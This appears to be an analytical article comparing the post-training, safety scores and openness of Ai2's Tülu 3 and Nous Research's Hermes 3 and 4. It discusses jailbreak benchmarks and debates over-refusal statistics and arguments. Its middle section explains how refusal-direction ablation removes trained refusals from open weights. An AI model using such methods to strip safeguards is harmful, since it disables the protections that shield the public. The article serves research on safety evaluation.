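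Ai2 changed the settings of several general benchmarks for the 405B comparison, but it describes the safety score the same way at every size. The safety score of Meta's Instruct model rose from 76.5 at 70B to 86.8 at 405B, and Hermes 3 also scored higher at the larger size. A harder test therefore probably doesn't explain Tülu's decline.

Meta's findings also gave reason to expect a different result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70B model to become comparably safe. The larger model was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless borderline ones. Tülu fits this pattern between 8B and 70B, where the same SFT data produced a slightly higher score in the larger model. If the pattern had continued, the same share of safety data should have been more than enough at 405B. But Meta's comparison covers only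 the two smaller sizes, and its safety data and tests differed from Ai2's.

A more likely explanation is that the doubled batch size left the 405B model with fewer updates. Two passes over the SFT data gave it about 7,300 updates, compared with about 14,700 for the 70B model. The learning rate was the same, so the 405B model may have fitted the examples less closely.

If the 405B model changed less in both stages, it would have learned fewer refusals during SFT and lost fewer during DPO. Its safety score did fall less during DPO, by 2.2 points compared with 5.4 for the 70B model. One cause could explain both the lower score after SFT and the smaller drop during DPO, but this is a guess without a 405B run at another learning rate.

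After SFT, the 405B model scored 82.4 on IFEval and the 70B model scored 82.1, which is not clear evidence either way. The larger model was at least as good at following instructions, but it might have scored higher with more updates, since larger models are usually better at this.

Chance may have contributed too. Ai2 had only one SFT run at 405B, but at 70B it kept the run with the best average score, which could have favoured a model that happened to do well on safety. A 6.7-point difference seems large for chance alone.

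The missing benchmark breakdown would help to separate these explanations. If the 405B model lost points mainly on DoAnythingNow, the problem might be its greater ability to follow complicated templates. If it also scored lower on direct requests, that would suggest it learned less from the safety data overall. Ai2 released the 405B weights saved after each training stage, so another group could find out by running about 5,400 prompts through each version.

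## Hermes 3: refusals removed and the system prompt obeyed

Ai2 devoted an eighth of its SFT prompts to safety, while Nous filtered refusals out of its data on principle. Teknium and colleagues contrast Hermes 3 with commercial models that "may refuse instructions on moral grounds", and write that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". They argue that guardrails should be left to the surrounding system, both because the model lacks direct agency and because guardrails inside it cut off lines of thought in advance, whatever the user's purpose.

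The Hermes 3 Technical Report calls a model neutral if it adopts the world view of its system prompt. For example, the same weights should serve a pest-control company whose system prompt invites questions about killing weevils and a children's cooking site whose system prompt forbids them.

On its download page, Nous Research describes this as control "given to the end user". People who run the model themselves do have that control, since they write their own system prompt. On a hosted service, the deployer usually writes it, and a model that obeys it exactly will also obey instructions the user would dislike, such as one to recommend only the deployer's products.

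Nous demonstrates this obedience mainly with examples. In one, Hermes 3 405B, told to speak only in Shakespearean prose, correctly counted "a trio" of the letter "r" in "strawberry". The closest measurement is IFEval, where Hermes scored below Meta's Instruct model in both Nous's tests and Ai2's. IFEval puts its instructions in the user's message, so it doesn't directly test obedience to a system prompt, but these scores give no reason to think Hermes follows instructions more exactly than Instruct does.

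### What Nous changed in the data

Teknium and colleagues mention removing refusals in half a sentence, in a list of routine filters. They do not explain how they identified refusals, how many they found, or whether they kept any.

The filter presumably deleted whole conversations, the request along with the refusal. If it deleted a refusal of the question about poisoning dinner guests, Hermes never trained on that question, and its response depends on what the base model would have done and on what Hermes learned from other examples. To train refusals away, Nous would have needed examples in which the model answers such questions.

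The "Steering and Alignment" category may contain answers to requests that other models refuse, but the name could equally cover practice in obeying system prompts or questions about the model's identity. Teknium and colleagues give only the category's name and its size, 10 million tokens, which would be about 20,000 conversations at 500 tokens each. The later Hermes 4 report links to a copy of the Hermes 3 dataset, where readers can look for answers to such requests and for refusals that the filter missed.

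### The answers to an empty system prompt

With an empty system prompt, Hermes 3 405B does not always behave like an assistant. When Nous Research greeted it and asked who it was, the model replied that it didn't know who or where it was and couldn't remember anything. Nous's launch post includes a similar conversation in which the user also asked what the model could see. The model described a room with unfamiliar furniture and begged for information about itself.

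In the technical report, Teknium and colleagues attribute this to Hermes's high sensitivity to its system prompt, especially at 405B, which means an empty prompt does not necessarily bring out the helpful assistant. Nous describes the behaviour more dramatically in the launch post, calling it "Amnesia Mode", inviting the public to uncover "the labyrinth lurking within the weights", and listing artificial consciousness among the subjects it wants to experiment with.

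Roleplay is a simpler explanation. The model put its actions between asterisks, as people do in online roleplay, and roleplaying accounted for 24 million tokens of its training data. Nous had also trained it to take its character from the system prompt. When the prompt supplies no character, the model must still answer "Who are you?", and someone who has lost their memory is a plausible character for it to play. Asking that character to look around the room continues the scene.

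The two published answers begin with the same 22 words, although the questions differed slightly. This suggests the model had learned one strongly preferred way to continue from such an opening.

A sample exchange on the download page complicates the explanation a little. The system prompt tells the model that it is Hermes 3, a conscious superintelligence developed by a man named Teknium. The model's answer repeats most of this and adds that Nous Research created it, which the prompt does not mention. If Hermes really wrote that answer, it had learned who made it but did not use that information when the system prompt was empty. Ai2's staff wrote answers about Tülu's identity by hand, which may have prevented the same problem.

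Nous first believed that only the 405B model behaved this way. After users reproduced the behaviour in the smaller versions, Nous corrected its post to say that the behaviour becomes rarer as the models get smaller. One possible reason is that the 405B model stayed closer to its base model, because Nous trained it at half the learning rate of the others and with far fewer updates. A base model may continue a scene more readily than a heavily trained assistant. Nous did not publish how often the behaviour occurs at each of the three sizes, so this explanation remains a guess.

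### The safety scores

Ai2 measured refusal in Hermes 3 with the same six benchmarks it used for Tülu. Lambert and colleagues report a safety score of 65.8 for the 405B model and 57.9 for the 70B model. They give separate results only for the smaller one:

| Benchmark | Hermes 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 54.7 | 80.6 | −25.9 |
| XSTest | 89.3 | 87.1 | +2.2 |
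| WildGuardTest | 66.6 | 81.3 | −14.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 56.3 | 71.0 | −14.7 |
| DoAnythingNow | 26.7 | 80.0 | −53.3 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 53.8 | 59.2 | −5.4 |

The safety score of the 70B model is the plain average of its six results:

$$\frac{54.7 + 89.3 + 66.6 + 56.3 + 26.7 + 53.8}{6} = \frac{347.4}{6} = 57.9$$

It was far easier to get harmful answers from Hermes than from Meta's model, but Hermes still refused many harmful requests. It refused more than half of HarmBench's direct requests. It responded correctly to about 402 of XSTest's 450 prompts. Even if all 48 errors were answers to harmful prompts, it would still have refused 152 of the 200 harmful prompts, or 76%.

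Disguised requests worked much better. Hermes refused only 80 of the 300 prompts in DoAnythingNow, and that benchmark alone accounts for nearly half of its deficit to Instruct. Its score on WildJailbreakTest looks respectable beside Instruct's until one works out what it means. If the harmful and harmless prompts each make up half of the score, as seems likely, then:

$$\frac{R_{\text{harmful}} + (100 - R_{\text{harmless}})}{2} = 53.8$$

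Here $R$ is the percentage of prompts that the model refused, so Hermes refused disguised harmful prompts only 7.6 percentage points more often than disguised harmless ones. The gap was 18.4 points for Instruct and 72.4 points for Tülu 3 70B.

At 405B, Hermes scored 21 points below Instruct. Including safety in Ai2's average widens its overall deficit from 3.7 points to 5.5.

Lambert and colleagues mention no system prompt for their safety tests. If they used none, they tested Hermes where its behaviour is least defined. A system prompt telling it to decline illegal requests might have raised the score considerably, and one telling it to help with everything might have lowered it. Because Nous designed Hermes to rely on the system prompt, either result would have been more informative about that design than the single published score.

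### Why Hermes still refused

Errors by WildGuard can't explain most of these refusals. If WildGuard errs 5% of the time in each direction, as in the earlier example, the measured refusal rate of 54.7% on HarmBench corresponds to a true rate of (54.7 − 5) / 0.90, or 55.2%. If Hermes had never refused, WildGuard would have had to mislabel more than half of the answers. WildGuard may err more often on unusual answers, such as those of a confused amnesiac.

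Some refusals probably survived Nous's filter. If Nous searched for refusal phrases with a list as weak as the one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, over 40% of the refusals in its collection would have stayed in the training data. Most of these would have been polite redirections, which could have taught Hermes to decline politely.

The base model is a third possible source of refusals. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for common refusal phrases. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless instructions, according to the post's summary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), however, states that base models do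 not refuse harmful requests.

Prompt format may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2024 paper's tests of base models, nothing came before the instruction, while the LessWrong researchers mostly marked it as a user's message and left the assistant's reply for the model to complete. In such a dialogue, a refusal is often a likely next line. One commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format. With an added sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by saying it was unable to comply. Another commenter suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

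This fits the pattern in Hermes's scores. Its chat format labels the model's turn as the assistant's, which may be enough to trigger refusals learned in pre-training. Jailbreak templates often tell the model to play another character, and Hermes, trained to adopt whatever character it is given, refused far fewer of those prompts.

The two studies also looked for the mechanism inside the network. At each token, every layer of a model produces activations, a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful instructions, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and called the result the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation $c$, they subtracted the part of $c$ that lies along it:

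$$c' = c - (c \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If each activation had only two numbers, $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = (5, 10)$ would give $c \cdot \hat{r} = 11$, so $c' = (5, 10) - (6.6, 8.8) = (-1.6, 1.2)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$. Removing the refusal direction this way nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, and adding it made them refuse over 88% of harmful instructions. Chat training in these two families seems to have strengthened a mechanism already present in the base models.

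The reason base models learn to refuse is less clear. Web pages collected after November 2022 contain ChatGPT conversations, including refusals, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 well after that date. But LLaMA 1, whose data are older, also refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were short, blunt and often framed as incompetence, and they persisted after the researchers removed the refusal direction. Participants in the discussion pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's pre-training data, and that "sorry, I don't know how to do that" is common online anyway.

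None of these experiments used Llama 3.1 405B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) comes closer: it studies the refusal direction in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and also notes that base models refuse some harmful requests. The 48% average for base models is suggestively close to Hermes's 54.7% on HarmBench, but the models, prompts and counting methods all differed.

Other fine-tuned Llama models also support this explanation. On Ai2's safety tests, Hermes 3 70B scored higher than two 8B models from outside groups and lower than a version of Tülu 3 8B trained without safety data. Its filtered training data therefore did not make it unusually compliant, at least compared with these smaller models. The evidence best supports the base model as the source of its refusals, though refusals the filter missed may also have contributed by an unknown amount. Running Ai2's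 tests on the 405B base model in Hermes's chat format would show how much Nous's training changed the model's behavior.

### Hermes 4 and RefusalBench

In August 2025, Nous Research returned to the 405B base model for Hermes 4, which it announced as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". Hermes 4 is a hybrid reasoning model that can either answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first.

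In the Hermes 4 report, Teknium and colleagues describe a dataset of about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as many tokens as in Hermes 3. About two thirds of the examples contain reasoning. Nous produced many of the others by having language models turn passages of web text into other kinds of document, then generate instructions and answers from those documents. Another model graded each answer. For reasoning tasks, Nous generated several solutions and kept those that passed one of about a thousand verifiers. RLVR uses the same kind of program, but Nous used the verifiers to select SFT examples. It also kept a large part of the Hermes 3 data. Training made about three passes through the whole dataset.

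For Hermes 4, Nous also built its own test of refusals, RefusalBench. Its staff identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. In 29 categories, a model scores by not refusing. In the other three, it scores by refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. These are some of the scores, averaged over five runs:

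| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning | 74.3 |
| Hermes 4 70B, reasoning | 59.5 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 70B, direct answers | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B, direct answers | 43.2 |
| Hermes 4 14B, direct answers | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
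| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

Hermes 4 refused much less than most of its competitors, but it still refused many prompts. The 405B model lost over two fifths of the available points in reasoning mode and more than half when it answered directly. Most categories reward compliance, so most of those losses must have been refusals. Its lead over Grok 4 is uncertain, because each score is based on 166 prompts and has a sampling error of nearly four points.

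In reasoning mode, larger Hermes models refused more often. This is weak evidence that larger models, which Nous trained at lower learning rates, keep more of their base model's behavior. The 14B model started from Qwen3 rather than Llama, and refusals did not rise with size when the models answered directly.

RefusalBench has the same weakness as Ai2's safety score, except that it mostly rewards answers instead of refusals. Outside the three exceptions, an answer about weevils and an answer about poisoning guests would earn the same credit, so a higher total could mean less over-refusal, more help with harm, or both. The total also doesn't show how models did on the exceptions. The score of 4.8 for gpt-oss-20b corresponds to about eight prompts, so either the three categories contain few prompts, or the model responded to some of them in ways that the judge did not count as refusals, such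 as supportive advice to someone in distress. Readers can check this in the evaluation answers that Nous released.

A different benchmark, also called *RefusalBench*, handles this better. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set share a framing but rise in risk from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). Another 15 prompts, which every model should refuse, serve as a control. This design lets readers see whether a model responds to the risk of a request or merely to its subject.

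Teknium and colleagues also complain of "policy rigidity", the tendency of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add disclaimers even to plainly fictional prompts. Hermes 4 more often stayed in character. When they changed "assistant" to "me" in the marker that opens the model's turn and added a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 often wrote as a peer in the first person. These observations come from selected conversations rather than measured rates, but they fit the simpler explanation of the amnesia, that the model uses the prompt to infer who is speaking.

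Nous has since given the Hermes name to an app. The Decoder's *Nous Research releases Hermes Desktop, an open-source AI agent for every platform* describes software that can work through email, messaging services and the computer's terminal, with access to over 300 models through Nous's portal. Such an app supplies the agency that Nous had said language models lack. Nous can also put its guardrails in the app, which can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do.

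### User control and downloaded weights

One argument for Nous's approach is that models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes asking Claude and Gemini models to rewrite harmful requests as safe ones, a harmless task that is useful for building tests. Adding "for AI safety research" made some of the models refuse more often. A deployer who knows why someone is asking can make better exceptions than a developer who must set one rule for everybody.

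Refusals also give power to whoever trains the model. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, examines government censorship and finds substantially higher refusal rates in models from China than in models from elsewhere. Few people who want models to refuse requests for bomb recipes would defend such refusals, but developers can use the same training methods for both. Users of a model that follows its system prompt don't have to accept its developer's politics, although training data can influence answers in less visible ways.

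However, downloaded weights come without a surrounding system. A company can put a filter around Hermes to protect itself from its customers, and the WildGuard experiment suggests that such filters can work well. But someone who downloads the model to cause harm will not install one, which leaves refusals trained into the weights as the only guardrail.

A model can also cause some harms just by writing. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. It counts near-zero compliance by GPT and Claude models as progress and Gemini 3 Pro's readiness to comply as a failure. On this view, a persuasive text is dangerous as soon as somebody reads it, even if the model could not act by itself.

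Defenders of Nous can reply that refusals in open weights protect very little. Anyone with the weights can edit them to remove the refusal direction, without further training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning on apparently harmless data can weaken safety training. But it concludes that developers should also test whether refusals survive the changes that users of open weights can easily make. The fragility of refusals is therefore a reason to strengthen them as well as a reason to omit them.

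The danger Hermes 3 added depends on what was already available. Meta had published the base model and Instruct, and a capable group could have weakened the refusals of either, but Nous saved others that work. The 405B version was poorly suited to casual misuse because even its compressed 8-bit form needs about 430 GB of GPU memory. Most people would have to use it through a hosting company, which can add a filter. The objection about missing guardrails is stronger for the 8B and 70B versions, which far more people can run on their own machines.

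A model can also refuse harmful requests without over-refusing harmless ones. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones ($r = -0.03$). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Comparing different models can't show what would happen if a developer changed one of them, but Tülu 3 70B provides similar evidence. It refused nearly all of HarmBench's requests and still scored higher than Hermes on XSTest. Nous could probably have reduced over-refusal without removing refusals altogether, but it would have had to decide which requests the model should refuse.

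Nous made some of those decisions with Hermes 4. By rewarding refusal in three categories of RefusalBench, it accepted that a model should sometimes refuse regardless of its instructions. That is hard to reconcile with its 2024 claim that guardrails belong outside the model. The exceptions are narrow, and a scoring rule does not show that Nous trained the model to follow them. But they mean that Nous and Ai2 now disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and the two groups would still differ widely on most of the benchmark's 32 categories.

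## What was published, what stayed hidden and who used it

Nous Research released the Hermes 3 dataset on 11 July 2025, according to its list of releases, almost eleven months after the technical report of 14 August 2024. Until then, nobody outside Nous could count the refusals left in the training data. Nous calls the release the "complete dataset used in pretraining of Hermes 3 models", presumably meaning fine-tuning, since Meta did the pre-training. Readers can check whether the dataset is complete by comparing it with the 390 million tokens and eight categories in the technical report. Nous's list has no entry for the preference pairs it used in its DPO trials.

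Nous had released such data before. In *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, Willison (2024) noted in February that Teknium had just published the data behind earlier Hermes models, a 2 GB file of more than a million examples. In the Hermes 3 report, by contrast, Teknium and colleagues cite only one existing dataset as a source, a public collection of tool-use examples.

### Disclosure item by item

The table compares what the developers released. It includes Olmo 3, a later Ai2 model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call the model "fully open" because Ai2 also published the pre-training data.

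| | Tülu 3 405B | Hermes 3 405B | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights after each stage | Yes | Had only one stage | No | Yes |
| Pre-training data | No (Meta's) | No (Meta's) | No | Yes |
| Post-training data | Yes | SFT data, since July 2025 | No | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Only the name of a public framework | No | Yes |
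| Training settings | Yes, with contradictions | Most | Some | Yes |
| Failed experiments | Yes, some without scores | DPO, with scores only at 8B | Some | Some |
| Safety data | Yes | None described | Methods and results only | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Names of public tools | Test settings | Yes |

Ai2 released a separate preference mixture for each model size and its tool for finding test questions in training data. Nous trained with a modified version of Axolotl, a public framework, but didn't list the modifications in its report. The report gives the learning rate and adapter size for DPO, but not $\beta$.

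Ai2 disclosed more, but it published conflicting settings for the 405B reinforcement learning run, which anyone repeating the run would first have to resolve. Lambert and colleagues list one PPO update per batch and answers of up to 1,024 tokens, while the model's download page lists four updates and 2,048 tokens. Ai2 used four updates for the smaller models, so someone may have copied that number to the page by mistake. However, four updates would help explain the slow training, because the estimate that training used at most 4% of the GPUs' peak speed assumed one update, and four would raise it to about 16%. PPO's clipping would also matter more with four updates.

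Errors in the evaluation code can matter even more, as Ai2's results for its 8B model show. On the download page, Tülu 3 8B averages 64.8 and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a similar model from Alibaba, averages 57.8. In the updated paper, Tülu averages 65.1 and Qwen 66.5. Qwen's entire rise comes from corrections on two tests, which raised its BigBenchHard score from 21.7 to 70.2 and its MATH score from 14.8 to 69.9. On the download page, Ai2 refers readers to the paper for the fixed evaluations. The claim that Tülu 3 surpasses Qwen 2.5 is still in the paper's abstract, but after the correction it holds only for the 70B model.

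### Where openness ends

In March 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* (2026) praised Ai2's documentation of its code but listed the base model's training data as unknown. It also called the base model "irrevocably closed" in its hardware entry, which overstates the secrecy, since Meta published the number of GPUs and the hours they ran. Ai2 also overstates the secrecy by saying on its download page that the size of Meta's training corpus is unknown. Meta gives the size as 15.6 trillion tokens, though outsiders do not have the text itself.

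Without that text, nobody outside Meta can check whether memorised MATH problems contributed to the gain at 405B. Ai2 could make that check for Olmo 3. For a set of 7B models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, Ettinger and colleagues removed problems that also appeared in the pre-training data. A gain in those models is therefore unlikely to come from exact copies, though paraphrases could have remained.

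Ai2 relied on closed models to produce answers and labels. It published these outputs, so other groups can repeat the training, but they can't repeat the labelling exactly unless OpenAI keeps the same version of GPT-4o available.

Ai2 warns on the download page that Tülu 3 is subject to the Gemma Terms of Use and the Qwen licence as well as Meta's licence, because its training data includes outputs from the open-weight Gemma and Qwen models. For its next models, Ai2 replaced the models with restrictive licences that had written answers, but it kept GPT-4o as the judge.

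### What companies had already published

Commercial developers had published a good deal by January 2025, including much of what Ai2 built on, even though Ai2 found no released post-training data for any of the top 50 chatbots.

Lambert and colleagues trace the standard practice of training a model on example answers and then on preferences to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Meta had described its own post-training in the Llama 3 paper, and DeepSeek had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek also released the R1 weights and described how it trained the model.

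Companies had released training data too. About a quarter of Tülu's SFT prompts came from Google's FLAN v2 (89,982 prompts), NVIDIA's OpenMathInstruct 2 (50,000) and Aya (100,000), from Cohere's research arm. NVIDIA had also published a preference dataset, HelpSteer2, but Ai2 chose not to use it because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT, the collection of conversations whose legal status worried Ai2.

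These companies did not release the complete set of examples used to train their own leading assistants, or the code for training on them. This matters particularly for refusals. Meta published findings on how much safety data its models needed, but readers can't see which borderline requests it trained them to answer and which to decline, as they can for each request in Tülu's data.

Companies later became more open in some ways and less open in others. Olmo 3's SFT data include 113,777 coding prompts from a post-training collection that NVIDIA released in 2025, and its reinforcement learning uses several changes to GRPO from DAPO, a method published by ByteDance. But Alibaba released its Qwen 3 32B assistant without the base model, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so outside groups could not train their own assistant from that base as Nous and Ai2 had done with Llama 3.1 405B.

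### Experiments that failed

Lambert and colleagues wanted to report negative results so that other open projects would know which approaches to avoid. Two of the methods they dropped were online DPO and rejection sampling.

In online DPO, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model trains on that pair before writing more, so all the data are on-policy. Ai2 used a reward model as the judge, training it first on about 82,000 public preference pairs and then on Ai2's own pairs of mathematics solutions.

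Ai2 ran online DPO on mathematics problems for 200,000 episodes, starting from a DPO version of Tülu 3. Scores on GSM8K improved little or not at all, and scores on MATH fell. Changing the sampling temperature (which controls how varied the answers are) and the strength of the KL penalty did not fix this.

RLVR also trains on the policy's own answers and started from a DPO model, but it improved the mathematics scores, probably because a program checks the final number and good style doesn't affect that check. The loss functions and prompts also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

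In rejection sampling, a model writes several new answers to each SFT prompt, a judge picks the best, and the trainers use the results to build the next round of data. The losing answers can serve as rejected answers for DPO. Lambert and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 as one of the leading models that used the method. Ai2 found the gains too small to justify the compute. Public models often struggled to pick the best answer, and results were much better when the judge could also choose the original answer. This suggests that many of the new answers were worse than the originals, which is plausible because GPT-4o had written so many of the originals.

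Ai2 gives no scores for either experiment and says it did not explore online DPO extensively. Other groups can learn from the experiments where the difficulties are, but not how large the losses were or whether a better judge would have reversed them.

Ai2 later used a similar idea for Olmo 3, with programs as judges. It had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, write up to 16 answers to each coding prompt and kept those that passed a set of tests. Because a stronger model wrote the answers, this was distillation rather than self-improvement, but it avoided the problems Ai2 had previously had with weak judges.

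Other labs have also reported failed experiments, so Ai2's reports are less unusual than its emphasis on them might suggest. Nous had reported its disappointing DPO trials, and Meta had reported its failed attempt to train the 405B model on code the model had generated. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes failed attempts with reward models that score each step of a solution and with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. Ai2 went further by releasing its data and code, so that others can retry what failed.

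### Tülu 3.1 and OLMo 2

Ai2 itself reused the recipe almost immediately, releasing a new 8B version, Tülu 3.1, in February 2025. According to Featherless' *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B* (2025), the main change was the use of GRPO for the final stage. Ai2 had suggested the same change for future work at 405B.

OLMo 2 was a stronger test because Ai2 had trained the base models itself. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) say in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that all three stages carried over easily. The SFT mixture for the 7B and 13B models has 939,104 prompts, 240 fewer than Tülu's. Tülu's mixture contained exactly 240 prompts whose answers Ai2 had set by hand, such as those about the model's identity, so Ai2 probably removed these.

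The settings transferred to OLMo 2 less well than the data did. OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Llama 3.1, which is another reason to doubt that Ai2's few trials found the best rates for the 405B model. Removing the non-English examples lowered OLMo 2's average score by about half a point, even though Ai2 had not designed the model for those languages.

Walsh and colleagues also cleaned the data for the 1B and 32B models. They had a model solve each persona-based mathematics problem five times and kept only the problems on which a majority of the solutions agreed. They removed examples that mentioned a knowledge cutoff date, because models trained on them tended to invent such dates. This left 866,138 prompts, about 73,000 fewer than before. Tülu 3 405B had been trained on the uncleaned data, including any wrong solutions it contained.

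Ai2 ran the same MATH and safety tests after each stage of OLMo 2:

| OLMo 2 size | MATH: SFT | MATH: DPO | MATH: final | Safety: SFT | Safety: DPO | Safety: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 13.2 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 7B | 25.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 13B | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| 32B | 35.9 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

DPO raised the MATH score at all four sizes, as it had for Tülu 3 8B and 70B. Of the seven models, only the 405B scored lower after DPO, so poor tuning at 405B is a more likely explanation than a fault in the recipe.

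The results also weaken Ai2's suggestion that RLVR helps mathematics more in larger models. With GRPO, the 1B model gained 6.6 points during RLVR and the 32B model gained 2.9. The comparison is rough because the two models started from very different scores.

As with Tülu 3, the safety score was highest after SFT and fell in both later stages at every size. Most of the drop came during DPO for the three smaller models, but the 32B model lost 7.9 points in total, 6.0 of them during RLVR. Its RLVR prompts included formatting constraints, and training on them may have made it more likely to follow instructions in jailbreaks. However, the 7B model trained on the same kinds of prompts and lost only 0.4 points.

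### What Olmo 3 kept and changed

By late 2025, Ai2 was using the three stages to train reasoning models. Olmo 3 Think kept most of Tülu's safety prompts and its 8-gram search for test questions. Nearly everything else changed:

| | Tülu 3 405B | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 939,344 | 2,253,916 |
| Writers of the answers | Mainly GPT-4o, other models and people | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
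| Preference pairs | GPT-4o rates four answers | A strong model's answer against a weak model's |
| Reinforcement learning method | PPO with a KL penalty | Modified GRPO without one |
| Rewards | Mathematics | Mathematics, code, instructions, chat |
| GPUs for generating and training | 16 and 240 | 160 and 64 |

Ai2 changed its preference data after a failed experiment, in which fine-tuning the model further on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B made it worse. But the model improved when Ai2 used the same answers as the chosen ones in DPO and answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to the difference in quality within each pair, which can teach the model something even if fine-tuning on the better answer no longer helps. The pairs need no ratings from GPT-4o, because Ai2 assumes that the larger model's answer is better.

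Reinforcement learning at 32B first ran for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300, which produced Olmo 3.1. The AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. Ai2 stopped because of limited compute and saw no sign that the gains had ended. It had said the same about Tülu 3 405B after 75 steps, which these results make more believable. Ai2 noticed no over-optimisation after removing the KL penalty, although weaker penalties had usually lowered Tülu's average.

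The safety scores changed in an unexpected way:

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Safety score |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 64.8 |
| After DPO | 65.3 |
| After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| After 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) | 83.6 |

After SFT, the score was almost 30 points below those of the OLMo 2 models, although Ai2 had reused Tülu's safety prompts. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 now generated the answers. DeepSeek's 32B distillation of R1 scored 63.6 on the same test, so Olmo may have acquired R1's tendency to comply. The cause isn't certain, because the safety prompts also made up a smaller share of the data (3.8% instead of 11.8%) and Ai2 changed how it sampled answers. If R1's answers were responsible, readers could learn little about how a model will behave from safety prompts published without the answers.

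The later rise in safety is also unexplained. In their summary of the longer run, Ettinger and colleagues say most benchmarks outside reasoning and instruction-following were largely unchanged, and they don't mention that safety rose by 14.8 points. None of the four kinds of reward was for safety. However, some of the chat prompts came from Tülu's SFT data, along with their reference answers, and a language model scored Olmo's answers against these. If harmful requests remained among the prompts, Olmo could have earned rewards for refusing as GPT-4o had. The dataset is public, so anyone can count the harmful requests in it.

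### Use outside Ai2 and the 405B weights

Other researchers used the smaller models and adopted the method. *VerIF*, a 2025 study, measured how often the SFT version of Tülu could satisfy a constraint in 64 attempts. That version is available only because Ai2 released the weights from each stage. Another group extended the method beyond Ai2's original tasks by building Multi-Subject RLVR, a set of college exam questions with answers by experts. Ai2 then included 7,129 of those questions in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Think.

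None of this work needed Tülu 3 405B. Ai2 reused the model's prompts, code and training stages in later models, but started those from other base models. Ai2's download page showed 268 downloads of the final 405B model in one month. That figure is a poor measure of research use, because one download can serve a whole laboratory and automated systems may account for others. The weights are also awkward to use because of their size.

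Better small models soon removed the main practical reason for using the 405B model. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scores 96.2 on MATH, compared with 67.3 for Tülu 3 405B. Ai2 tested the two under different conditions and let Olmo write far longer answers, but the 29-point gap is too wide for these differences to have changed which model scored higher. The 405B release is still unique in providing weights from before and after each stage, which researchers need to study how post-training changes a model of this size.

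Nous Research reused the Hermes 3 data for Hermes 4, but not the 405B weights. It also published Hermes 4's test answers along with its scores, whereas the Hermes 3 report included only the scores and a few selected conversations.
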